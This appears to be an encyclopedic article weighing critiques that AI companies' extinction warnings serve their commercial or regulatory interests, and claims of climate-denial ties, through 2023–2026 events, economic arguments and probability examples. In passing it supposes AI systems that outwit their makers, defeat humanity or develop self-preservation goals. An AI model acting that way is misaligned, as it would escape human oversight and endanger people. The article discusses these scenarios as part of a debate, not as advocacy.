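# Critiques linking AI-extinction warnings to industry interests and to climate-denial networks

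## What the critiques claim and who makes them

An extinction warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or nearly all humans, or permanently take control away from them. Philosophers and scientists have issued such warnings for years. Since 2023 the heads of frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, have issued them too, and this has provoked two critiques that concern the source of the warnings more than their content. The industry-interest critique is that extinction warnings benefit AI companies, whether or not the people who give them intend it. The climate-ties critique is that the warnings come from, or are backed by, people and groups that disputed climate science or fought climate policy. Neither critique, even if wholly correct, would show that AI is safe, because people with a motive to say something are sometimes right.

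### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best-known signers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Professors who study pandemics, nuclear technology and climate change also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

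Two months earlier, another open letter had called for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful models. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that executives of the major AI companies did not sign it. They did sign the one-sentence statement in May, which did not call for them to stop anything.

Critics responded within hours. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed to the Center's opaque funding and wondered whether the campaign was connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called the campaign "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff summarized the signers' message as "hold me back!"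 and called it a form of bluffing, but conceded in an email to the magazine that most of them mean well. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

### September 2026

The dispute returned three years later on a far larger scale, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing initial public offerings (IPOs). Both companies had announced in early June that they had filed preliminary papers, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary.

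On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.) According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure they work under, but not fake. He said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon also anticipated an obvious objection, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2026). He added that executives tend to sound more sensible in the press than in private.

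Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), then publicly backed Coxon: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views within days. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people saw Hubinger's reply as a communications blunder, while many others saw it as deliberate fear marketing weeks before the IPO.

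Then the chief executives joined in. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. The essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, which Anthropic promised to accept whatever its rivals did; agreed limits among companies in democratic countries; and, if possible, a deal with authoritarian governments. Amodei mentioned in passing that Anthropic's advocacy gets it "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Altman agreed with the essay. So did Elon Musk, whose company, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who chairs President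 Trump's council of science advisers, wanted the share sale paused until Coxon's claims had been investigated, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

Anthropic went ahead with the sale and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion. The underwriters also took up their option on extra shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares when Anthropic (2026) announced the closing on 20 November. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $93.5 billion. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, reported that the prospectus told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or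 existential risks to humanity". That is weak evidence of salesmanship, since US law requires companies to disclose material risks. It is also hard to tell from the price how the September warnings affected Anthropic, because the price was above the expected range but the valuation was well below the $2 trillion that people had talked of in September.

### Four different claims

Critics often run several accusations together, and each needs its own evidence.

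The simplest critique is that the warning is a sales pitch. Brian Merchant, then a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, wrote in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about the power of AI helps an executive like Altman to market it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, made the same case a month after Coxon resigned, and Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that such stories win press coverage and impress investors. The critique holds only if investors or customers take danger as a sign of power, and if the warnings attract more money than they scare away. The second condition may not hold, since AI stocks fell in the days after the September warnings.

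A second accusation is that the warnings distract from harm that AI already does. Baker's examples included exploited labour, stolen data and the climate cost of running the systems. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in September, Lennard (2026) called existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thought the press was overlooking a different problem, that US regulators no longer function. These arguments assume that attention is scarce and that present harms would have received some of the attention the warnings took. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, defended that assumption in Undark in 2023. He argued that money and attention are finite, and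 that the signers conceded this by using the word "priority". The assumption could still be wrong, because alarm about extinction might make people more worried about AI in general, including biased software. Researchers can test this by measuring people's concerns before and after they read a warning, which makes this the easiest accusation to investigate.

Another critique alleges regulatory capture, the shaping of rules so that they serve the regulated firms, for example by keeping out rivals. In its report on the 2023 statement, the Los Angeles Times recalled that Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation and so gained a say when lawmakers wrote it. Sacks says that Anthropic wants regulation in order to sideline its competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same. If they are right, the rules that the companies request must burden smaller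 firms or the makers of freely downloadable models more than the companies themselves, and the companies must keep supporting those rules once a legislature drafts them. Calo suspects nearly the opposite, that talk of a distant catastrophe yields white papers and workshops and spares the industry costly rules about present harms. The capture claim predicts that frontier companies will lobby for strict law, while Calo's predicts that they will lobby for lenient law, so a company's lobbying on a given bill can't support both.

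The climate-ties critique is the least developed. It requires named people or donors who first disputed climate science or fought climate policy, who now issue or pay for extinction warnings, and who matter to the effort. Ranking AI above climate change is not enough. Salon (2024) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large funder of work on AI risk, calling AI "by far the biggest risk" of this century, but that is a judgement about priorities and doesn't deny warming. In *Tech Billionaires’ AI Space Empire Fantasies*, Takver interviewed the science journalist Adam Becker for DeSmog, a site that investigates climate denial, and Becker called the billionaires' visions an insidious form of climate denial. But he was criticizing optimism about AI, specifically the promise that a godlike AI will fix the climate and carry humanity into space.

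Some climate sceptics are attacking the AI-extinction warnings. Watts Up With That? (2026), one of the best-known sites that dispute mainstream climate science, published a guest post that blames much of the alarm on a charity movement and calls it crazy to fund a campaign for global AI governance. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* accuses the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, of using the same apocalyptic script for climate and AI. Both articles show that people hostile to climate policy are not necessarily alarmed about AI.

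### Who the critics are

The critics come from camps that otherwise agree on little. One belongs to AI ethics and the political left. It includes the linguist Emily Bender; the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR; the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist; and the podcaster Paris Marx. Its members generally think that companies exaggerate what their systems can do, and they want more regulation on labour, transparency and the environment. Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball takes up this remark in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* to ask why journalists assume that the people who build AI know best about its future.

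Other critics are investors and officials who want less regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that calls for AI rules came from true believers and from firms that would profit from the rules. Roytburg (2025) reported that Sacks describes a $1 billion plot by what he calls a "Doomer Industrial Complex". These men expect AI to be enormously useful and fear that frightened legislators will hold it back.

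Conservative media share some of that fear but worry more about government than about market share. The Daily Wire summed up Coxon's message as a pitch for domestic and international regulation, and Dossier sees centralised control over society as the real aim. Other critics take the danger seriously but still distrust the companies. The Stop AI movement calls the companies' commitments empty words, and the academic Gary Marcus described their talk of a slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing". AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but objects when hypothetical superintelligence draws attention away from existing models that already need governing.

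Critics on the left and right both say that the warnings serve the industry, but they disagree about how. Lennard thinks executives gain by escaping scrutiny, while Sacks thinks they gain by inviting it. These suspicions would need different evidence, and neither corroborates the other.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Much of the argument about motives concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors fund much of the work on AI risk. Many in the movement accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in what we do now. On this view, if humanity might otherwise last for millions of years, extinction would end the lives of everyone alive and prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later, so even a small cut in its probability can outweigh a large benefit today. The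 philosopher Crary (2026), a critic of both ideas, traces their history to discussions about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing gave rise to an online community of self-described rationalists, used the phrase "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill gave their movement that name. By 2006 Ord was already working with Nick Bostrom, whose institute at Oxford studied the risks of advanced AI. These dates fall well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the companies cannot have invented the worry to sell their products, though they could have found it useful later.

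### Deception, convenient belief and selection

Suppose that extinction warnings do help AI companies. There are several ways this could come about, and only one involves lying.

Deception means that the speakers do not believe what they say, and Rushkoff's "bluffing" comes close to this charge. Deception should leave evidence, such as private messages in which executives laugh at the risk, or warnings that stop whenever there is nothing to sell. Coxon's testimony is evidence against it, since he reports more fear in private than in public. He is one witness and shares the beliefs in question, but a commentary in Fortune (2026) credits him with giving up his Anthropic shares to speak out. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, was less impressed and expected Coxon to find another well-paid job in AI safety within a week.

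Most of the careful critics do not allege deception. Calo thought that most of the 2023 signers were sincere but that market forces still shaped the statement. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* describes the early warnings as "as much a sales tactic as they were an earnest prediction". This is convenient belief, which people hold honestly but also profit from, and the profit may make them slower to question it. Ball suspects that technology companies cultivated a myth of dangerous genius for so long that they came to believe it. Such a belief is hard to detect from outside because the believer is sincere. The best evidence would be a person changing their view after their financial interest changes.

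Selection can fill AI companies with people who share a belief without anyone having been persuaded of it. If one computer scientist in twenty thought AI would soon become immensely powerful and possibly lethal, those people would be the most likely to found an AI company or apply to one, and nearly everyone at these companies would soon agree. Karpf makes a version of this argument. He accepts that Hubinger and Coxon mean what they say, but writes that practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the rationalist community, where careers, fortunes and romances overlap. On this account, the worries of a hundred employees are much weaker evidence than those of a hundred independent experts. It is difficult to say how much weaker, because selection also works in the other direction. Some of the people who find the danger intolerable never take the job, and others, like Coxon, leave.

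## How warning of extinction could benefit AI companies

The sales-pitch critique and the capture critique both depend on how customers, investors and legislators react to an extinction warning. They may react in ways that help the company, but they may also avoid its product or ban it.

### Danger as a sign of power

According to the sales-pitch argument, warning that AI could cause human extinction makes it sound valuable. An AI system that defeated humanity would need to make long plans, write excellent software, understand biology and manage money, and businesses would pay a great deal for those abilities. Serazio jokes that software capable of ending civilization ought to manage a few work emails. Listeners who accept this description of AI's abilities can keep believing it even if they think the catastrophe unlikely.

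Investors care more about how powerful the warnings make AI sound. Serazio describes AI as enormously expensive, with a business model that is still speculative, and argues that the investments will pay off only if people let AI into every part of their thinking lives. Investors might spend that much on the most powerful technology in history, but not on a better word processor. Extinction warnings can also suggest that this technology will arrive soon. Marx reads Coxon's resignation post as saying that the technology behind today's chatbots is close to improving itself without human oversight, which would bring many AI leaders near their goal of reproducing human intelligence in a computer. An investor can take that as a forecast of when their investment will pay off.

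Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applies the word "criti-hype" to the September warnings. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was writing in 2021 about academics and journalists who take a company's boasts at face value and then warn about them. For example, a critic who says that a social network can steer its users' minds at will is repeating what the company tells its advertisers.

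Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin essay, extends the word to people inside the companies. This matters because a seller who admits that the product might kill the buyer seems to be speaking against their own interest, and people tend to believe such admissions. Investors learn little from ordinary boasts, since every start-up makes them. But once listeners suspect that the admission helps sales, they will treat it as another boast.

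AI companies say they are building something they fear because less careful people would otherwise build it first, and Seymour sees another benefit to them in this argument. Fear of less careful developers was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, when Google had recently bought DeepMind. By this reasoning, greater danger gives a company a stronger reason to exist and to raise money quickly. The argument may also help with hiring, because a researcher who fears AI can join a company that promises to be careful instead of staying out of the field. But it can also lead staff to leave, as Coxon's departure shows.

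There is little direct evidence that warning of danger helps AI companies attract investment. *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) appeared in May, after Anthropic's research arm had published an agenda for dealing with a possible "intelligence explosion". It points out that companies like Anthropic regularly issue warnings and then take in tens of billions of dollars. But rapid progress in AI would produce both the alarm and the investment even if no investor ever read a warning. Testing whether the warnings themselves attract money would require comparing companies that have equally good models but warn of danger to different degrees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, noted that Anthropic's messages to investors in its IPO filing differed from its other rhetoric, which is slight evidence against the view that the company aims its public rhetoric at investors.

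Serazio's own study of more than seventy recent AI commercials raises another difficulty. It found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and the commercials encourage people to let AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. So when companies control every word of the message, they sell AI as a pleasant helper. Talk of danger might still impress investors, but in that case the sales pitch is mainly about raising capital, and critics have little evidence that it also attracts ordinary customers.

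### Bootleggers and Baptists

The capture argument predates the AI industry. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern in American regulation that he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Parts of the American South had laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they thought it wrong to sell alcohol on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also benefited because they had no legal competitors that day. The two groups never had to meet. Baptists gave politicians a moral reason they could state in public, and bootleggers had a financial reason to support the same politicians.

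Yandle's story also suggests a way to spot the bootleggers' influence on a law. The Baptists would have welcomed a crackdown on illegal stills as much as Sunday closing, but it would have ruined the bootleggers. If a law contains only measures that both groups like, the bootleggers probably had some influence on it.

In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" pattern to AI. He cast the true believers as the Baptists, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a small cartel of AI vendors and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He added that people paid to spread alarm are probably bootleggers too, and he expected the bootleggers to get their way because they are more cynical. Andreessen also has a financial interest, since his venture firm invests in start-ups that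 such a cartel would hurt.

The comparison doesn't fit AI perfectly, because AI executives give the warnings themselves, while Yandle's bootleggers kept quiet and let the Baptists make the public case. An executive may sincerely believe the warnings and also benefit from them, in which case it is hard to say which motive produced a given speech.

The day after the May 2023 statement, an AI researcher gave a reason in The Conversation why a leading company would need the government's help against its rivals. The researcher said that published research already explained almost everything involved in building ChatGPT, so competitors could copy it, and free versions would soon follow. A leaked memo, purportedly from Google, had conceded that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", business slang for something that keeps competitors out. Altman had suggested that the US government issue licences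 to those it trusted to train AI. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, which makes open models, remarked that licences "are a kinda moat".

The argument that licensing would keep out start-ups weakens as models become more expensive. If training a leading model costs billions of dollars, few start-ups can afford to try, with or without a licence. The remaining rivals are mostly other large companies and developers who give their models away, so the rules on open release matter most to the regulatory capture argument.

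Companies could also gain control over the rules without keeping anyone out of the market. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how the government will regulate them. Frightened legislators want expert advice, and the people who seem to understand the danger best work for the companies. Evidence of this control would concern who drafted a law rather than whom it burdens. Reason's libertarian critique, *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make the industry more concentrated and less transparent. Fear could have these effects even if no company wanted them.

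### A worked example of compliance costs

Whether a rule favours large companies depends on its details. For example, a hypothetical law might require every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on audits, lawyers and reports. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 billion, but 50% for a firm with revenue of $20 million. The smaller firm would probably close or sell itself to a larger one, leaving the large firm $10 million poorer but with one fewer competitor.

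The large firm may not benefit from this. If all the small firm's customers move to the large one, and half of the revenue they bring is profit, the large firm gains $10 million a year and only breaks even. It benefits only if the law removes several such firms, or one that would have become a serious competitor.

If developers with revenue below $500 million are exempt, the small firm pays nothing while the large firm still pays $10 million, which turns the large firm's advantage into a small disadvantage. Some unfairness remains, because a firm just above the threshold pays about 2% of its revenue. The large firm's advantage also disappears if compliance costs rise in proportion to revenue, since every firm then pays the same share.

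An exemption based on revenue helps less with open models. A developer who lets anyone download a model can't switch off the copies. If a law requires a reliable way to shut a model down, a company that keeps its model on its own servers can comply with some engineering work, but an open developer above the threshold has to give up open release. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that limits on open release make sense if the goal is to prevent an AI beyond human control, but add that they may hinder transparency and efforts to prevent monopolies.

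### What the warnings cost

The companies also run risks by frightening people. The most serious is that somebody will act on the warning. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes that demand in its title. Richards and colleagues ask why anyone who finds the threat plausible would not stop all AI research now and outlaw the chips it runs on. They mean this as a reason to doubt that most researchers believe in the threat, but a legislator who did believe in it might well support both measures.

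Extinction warnings can also hurt companies in lawsuits. Courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm it caused. A company whose senior staff have publicly put the chance of catastrophe above 10% will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen even a much smaller accident.

Warnings of extinction could also add to public anger at AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* describes a survey in which most voters said that AI is advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful. AI was also gaining importance for voters faster than any other issue. The survey doesn't show that the warnings caused this, and people have other reasons to be hostile. For example, a Pew survey found that most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Still, companies that need permission to build data centres have little to gain from making voters angrier.

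No other industry seems to sell its products by predicting that they will kill people. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its F-150 pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it as long as less cautious carmakers exist. Newport uses the example to criticize AI companies, Anthropic in particular, but their defenders can use it too. Drug advertisements list side effects because the law requires it, and airlines don't volunteer forecasts of crashes. If such predictions were good marketing, other industries would presumably have discovered it, so perhaps AI companies have another reason for making them.

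The comparison with trucks has a weakness, though, at the step on which the sales-pitch argument depends. A fire shows that a truck is defective and is no evidence of how much it can haul, but an AI system that outwits its makers has shown a great deal of ability. Danger could therefore be a selling point for AI. Weapons are perhaps the nearest precedent, since their makers advertise how deadly they are, but an army expects to control what it buys. A business that wants software to run its accounts also wants that software to follow instructions, and an extinction warning gives the business reason to doubt that it will.

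### Would a plot be irrational?

Scott Alexander, a blogger with long-standing ties to the rationalist community, thinks the critics' stories are plainly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he uses surveys to argue that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, and old statements to argue that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. His third argument is about incentives: such plots, if they were real, "would be incredibly dumb". This argument has considerable force because the warnings have drawbacks for the companies.

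Extinction looks like a poor choice of subject for an executive who cares only about the share price and wants to advertise a powerful product. Promising cures for cancer or publishing impressive test results would suggest power without suggesting that the government should close the company. Extinction also looks like a poor choice for an executive who wants a licensing law. Fraud or foreign espionage would be better topics, since legislators already know how to regulate them and would not conclude that the leading companies must stop work. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* makes a similar point about Sacks's charge that Anthropic is running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", suggesting that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make such enemies.

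Coxon reports that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. This also counts against the idea that they profit from fear, since people who did would have reason to sound more alarmed in public.

However, the argument is not conclusive even against the claim that there is a real plot. A ban would hurt the whole industry and might take years to arrive, whereas a company with a reputation for caution might win customers and recruits from its rivals this year. Clever people are also less likely to choose a foolish plan, but they may still have done so, since companies adopt foolish strategies fairly often.

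The argument that extinction warnings would be a stupid strategy is much weaker against critics who allege no plan. Serazio calls the alarm part of the sale, "intentional or not", and Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Suppose a hundred founders hold a wide range of honest opinions about AI. Investors give most of their money to founders who expect AI to change everything, and some of those founders also expect it to kill everyone. Journalists then quote the founders with the most money. Extinction warnings become prominent and well financed, even though nobody adopted them as a strategy.

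This is the strongest version of the critics' argument, but it has problems too. In the example, the founders' belief in AI's power attracts the investors. Their fear accompanies that belief, and they might have raised more money by keeping quiet about it. To show that the warnings themselves bring in money, critics would need evidence that investors respond to the fear as well as the optimism. The no-plot version also drops the most damaging part of the accusation, because it treats the speakers as sincere. The benefit to their companies may explain why the public hears from them so often, but it is no reason to call them dishonest.

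### When motive bears on truth

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from. Suppose a man who sells fire extinguishers tells a homeowner that the kitchen wiring is dangerous. His wish to make a sale doesn't affect whether the wiring is safe, and an electrician can check it. A critic who reasons that AI companies profit from extinction warnings, and that AI therefore won't cause extinction, commits this fallacy. A speaker's sincerity doesn't settle whether a claim is true either. Karpf accepts that the insiders believe their warnings but says that this is no reason for anyone else to believe them.

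The source of a claim matters when there is little else to go on. If a homeowner has no electrician to consult and only a salesman's word, the salesman's commission is a good reason to discount it. This largely applies to the one-sentence statement of 2023, which gave no argument and relied on the standing of its signers.

A full argument is different because readers can check its steps for themselves, and finding out who profits from it doesn't settle whether it is right. Seymour offers one against the extinction scenario. He says a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. He argues that researchers who speak of a model's goal are describing a regularity in its output, and that the frightening stories treat this description as a real cause that could produce new goals, such as self-preservation. A risk advocate could reply that a chess program beats people without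 wanting anything, and that a system that reliably acts as if it had a goal may be dangerous whatever is happening inside it.

When a company describes how an unreleased model behaved in a test, outsiders usually can't repeat the test and have to rely partly on the company's word. Readers can also ask what a particular witness is in a position to know. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) regards Coxon as a good source on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but rejects the forecast of extinction.

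How much a motive should reduce the weight of someone's warning can be calculated from the likelihood ratio. This is the probability that the person would give the warning if the risk is serious, divided by the probability that they would give it if the risk is not serious. Multiplying the odds that the risk is serious before the warning by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance the risk is serious, and that an executive would give a warning with probability 0.6 if it is serious and 0.3 if it is not. Of 100 imaginary worlds, 20 have a serious risk, and the executive gives a warning in 12 of them. The executive also gives a warning in 24 of the other 80. The risk is therefore serious in 12 of the 36 worlds with a warning, so hearing the warning raises the probability of a serious risk from 20% to 33%.

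Now suppose the executive expects warnings to raise the share price, and would give one with probability 0.6 whether or not the danger is real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 20% because the listener still has whatever reasons led to that figure. Self-interest can make a warning worthless as testimony without making the risk less likely. The warning would lower the probability only if the executive were more likely to give it when there was nothing to fear, and a wish to sell shares does not by itself have that effect.

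The dispute over motives is mostly about how likely these people would be to give a warning if the risk were not serious. Someone who gives up valuable shares to speak out seems less likely to do so without cause. If that lowered the probability from 0.3 to 0.1, the likelihood ratio would rise from 2 to 6, and the warning would raise a 20% estimate that the risk is serious to 60%. But a mistaken warning can come from an honest error as well as from salesmanship, and colleagues from one community may share the same error. Warnings from two executives who reached their views independently, each with a ratio of 2, would together raise the estimate from 20% to 50%. If the second executive is only repeating the first, the estimate stays at 33%.

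The same arithmetic applies to people who offer reassurance. If an executive would call AI safe whether or not it was, that assurance should also leave the listener's estimate at 20%. Alexander points out that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Agüera y Arcas, who helped write the case against making extinction a global priority, is a vice president at Google. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) concedes that well-funded groups promote the warnings, but argues that industry insiders promote much of the backlash for their own reasons.

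## What company leaders have said, before and after they had money at stake

If company leaders use extinction warnings as a business tactic, the warnings should begin around the time they become profitable, be most common at the firms with the most to gain, and grow stronger or weaker as a firm's interests change. Timing is the most useful of these tests, because a warning about AI made in 2013 was not meant to support a share sale in 2026. A change of tone is weaker evidence, since honest people also change their minds.

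### Early warnings

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his personal blog. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to strike but less likely to kill everyone. In part two, he asked governments to regulate the technology. His post *Technology predictions* lists experts who confidently dismissed inventions that later worked, and adds the "many otherwise smart people" who in 2015 thought superhuman AI was ridiculous.

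When Altman posted his warning in 2015, he ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and had no AI company to promote. Within months he was planning OpenAI with Musk, who had money and already feared AI. Musk alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that Altman had preyed on this fear to win his backing. If that is right, the warning was aimed at a potential funder, and the post is weaker evidence that Altman was sincere, even though he wrote it before OpenAI existed.

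Amodei's record is longer and harder to attribute to money. Alexander points to a 62-page transcript from October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, in which he, Yudkowsky and others debate what to do about superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told The New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking how to raise more money. Because Amodei hired him, Hedley may not be a neutral witness.

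The early evidence from DeepMind is more mixed. In 2011, when the company was a year old, its co-founder Shane Legg wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, was his "number 1 risk for this century". Torres quotes the remark in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) and describes how the company got its first money. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had helped to found, on the promises and perils of AGI. Afterwards Hassabis followed the investor Peter Thiel home and asked for support, and Thiel invested $1.85 million.

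In that small community, people who talked about AGI and its dangers also met people who might fund it. Legg's warning was not wholly disinterested, and the early record for Hassabis is mainly a conference talk. But almost nobody outside the community took the subject seriously, so a founder who only wanted to raise money in 2010 had many easier things to talk about.

### Executives who dismiss the danger

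In December 2024 the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely published a collection of statements about extinction by the heads of the largest technology companies. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and among their current leaders only Musk had said explicitly that AI threatens human existence. Others had dismissed the idea.

| Executive | Date | Remark | Interest in AI at the time |
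|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook (now Meta) | 2016 | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid | Ran a large AI research laboratory |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | 2018 | Called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" | Rented out computing power to AI developers |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | June 2023 | "Not at all worried" about AGI showing up | Had invested billions in OpenAI |
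| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2023 | Compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it | Made most of the chips that train large models |

By 2024, according to Salon, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI and Amazon $4 billion into Anthropic, both firms whose leaders issue extinction warnings. If the warnings made those firms more valuable, Nadella and Bezos had a reason to repeat them, or at least not to contradict them. But in December 2023, after Amazon had invested, Bezos said AI was much more likely to save people than to destroy them.

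Lovely's collection is not a random sample, and it has exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. In the same year, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told CBS that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

Critics can answer that highly profitable technology giants don't need dramatic warnings, and that the warnings help companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which had to raise money on the promise of what they would build. This is reasonable, but it narrows the critique from the technology industry to a few firms. The head of at least one giant also thought the warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 and asked him to tone them down, because Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would come to think companies like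 Facebook might do the world harm.

### Softer words from growing companies

Altman's public statements about AI became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In June 2015 he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great ...". In a November 2023 interview he said he did not think everyone would go extinct and expected "the best world ever". His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" does not mention extinction, and the only drawback it specifies is disruption to jobs. OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round early the next month.

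Amodei moved in the same direction. In October 2024 he published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay of about 14,000 words on how good the future could be, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely thinks investors, lawyers and regulators put new pressure on both men as their companies grew. They may also have changed their minds, since the chatbots of 2024 mostly did what people asked.

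Altman's tone does seem to have followed the company's needs, which gives critics some support. But if the warnings were simply a sales pitch, he should have talked about extinction more when the company was raising billions, and he talked about it less. A cynic could argue that fear helped attract Musk and the first engineers in 2015, and that optimism later worked better on investors and customers. That explanation fits Altman's record fairly well, but it would fit almost any record, because it counts both fear and optimism as salesmanship.

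In January 2026, Amodei again warned, in a 38-page essay, of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people acted quickly (Axios, *Anthropic's warning to the world*, 2026). Quartz thought the essay also read as a positioning statement. Anthropic was much larger by then than in 2024, so the pressures Lovely describes should have made Amodei more cautious about such warnings.

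### Warning and building at once

The actions of the same people give critics better evidence. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Musk signed it. His own AI company, xAI, was incorporated that same month, according to Nevada company records, and he announced it four months later. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI also signed, and his company released a new language model in April. A pause is most useful to a developer who is behind, and Musk needed time to hire researchers and buy chips.

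Not every signer behaved like this. Bengio, who ran no AI company, began campaigning about the dangers that year and said he regretted his life's work. It is therefore hard to infer a signer's motive from the signature alone.

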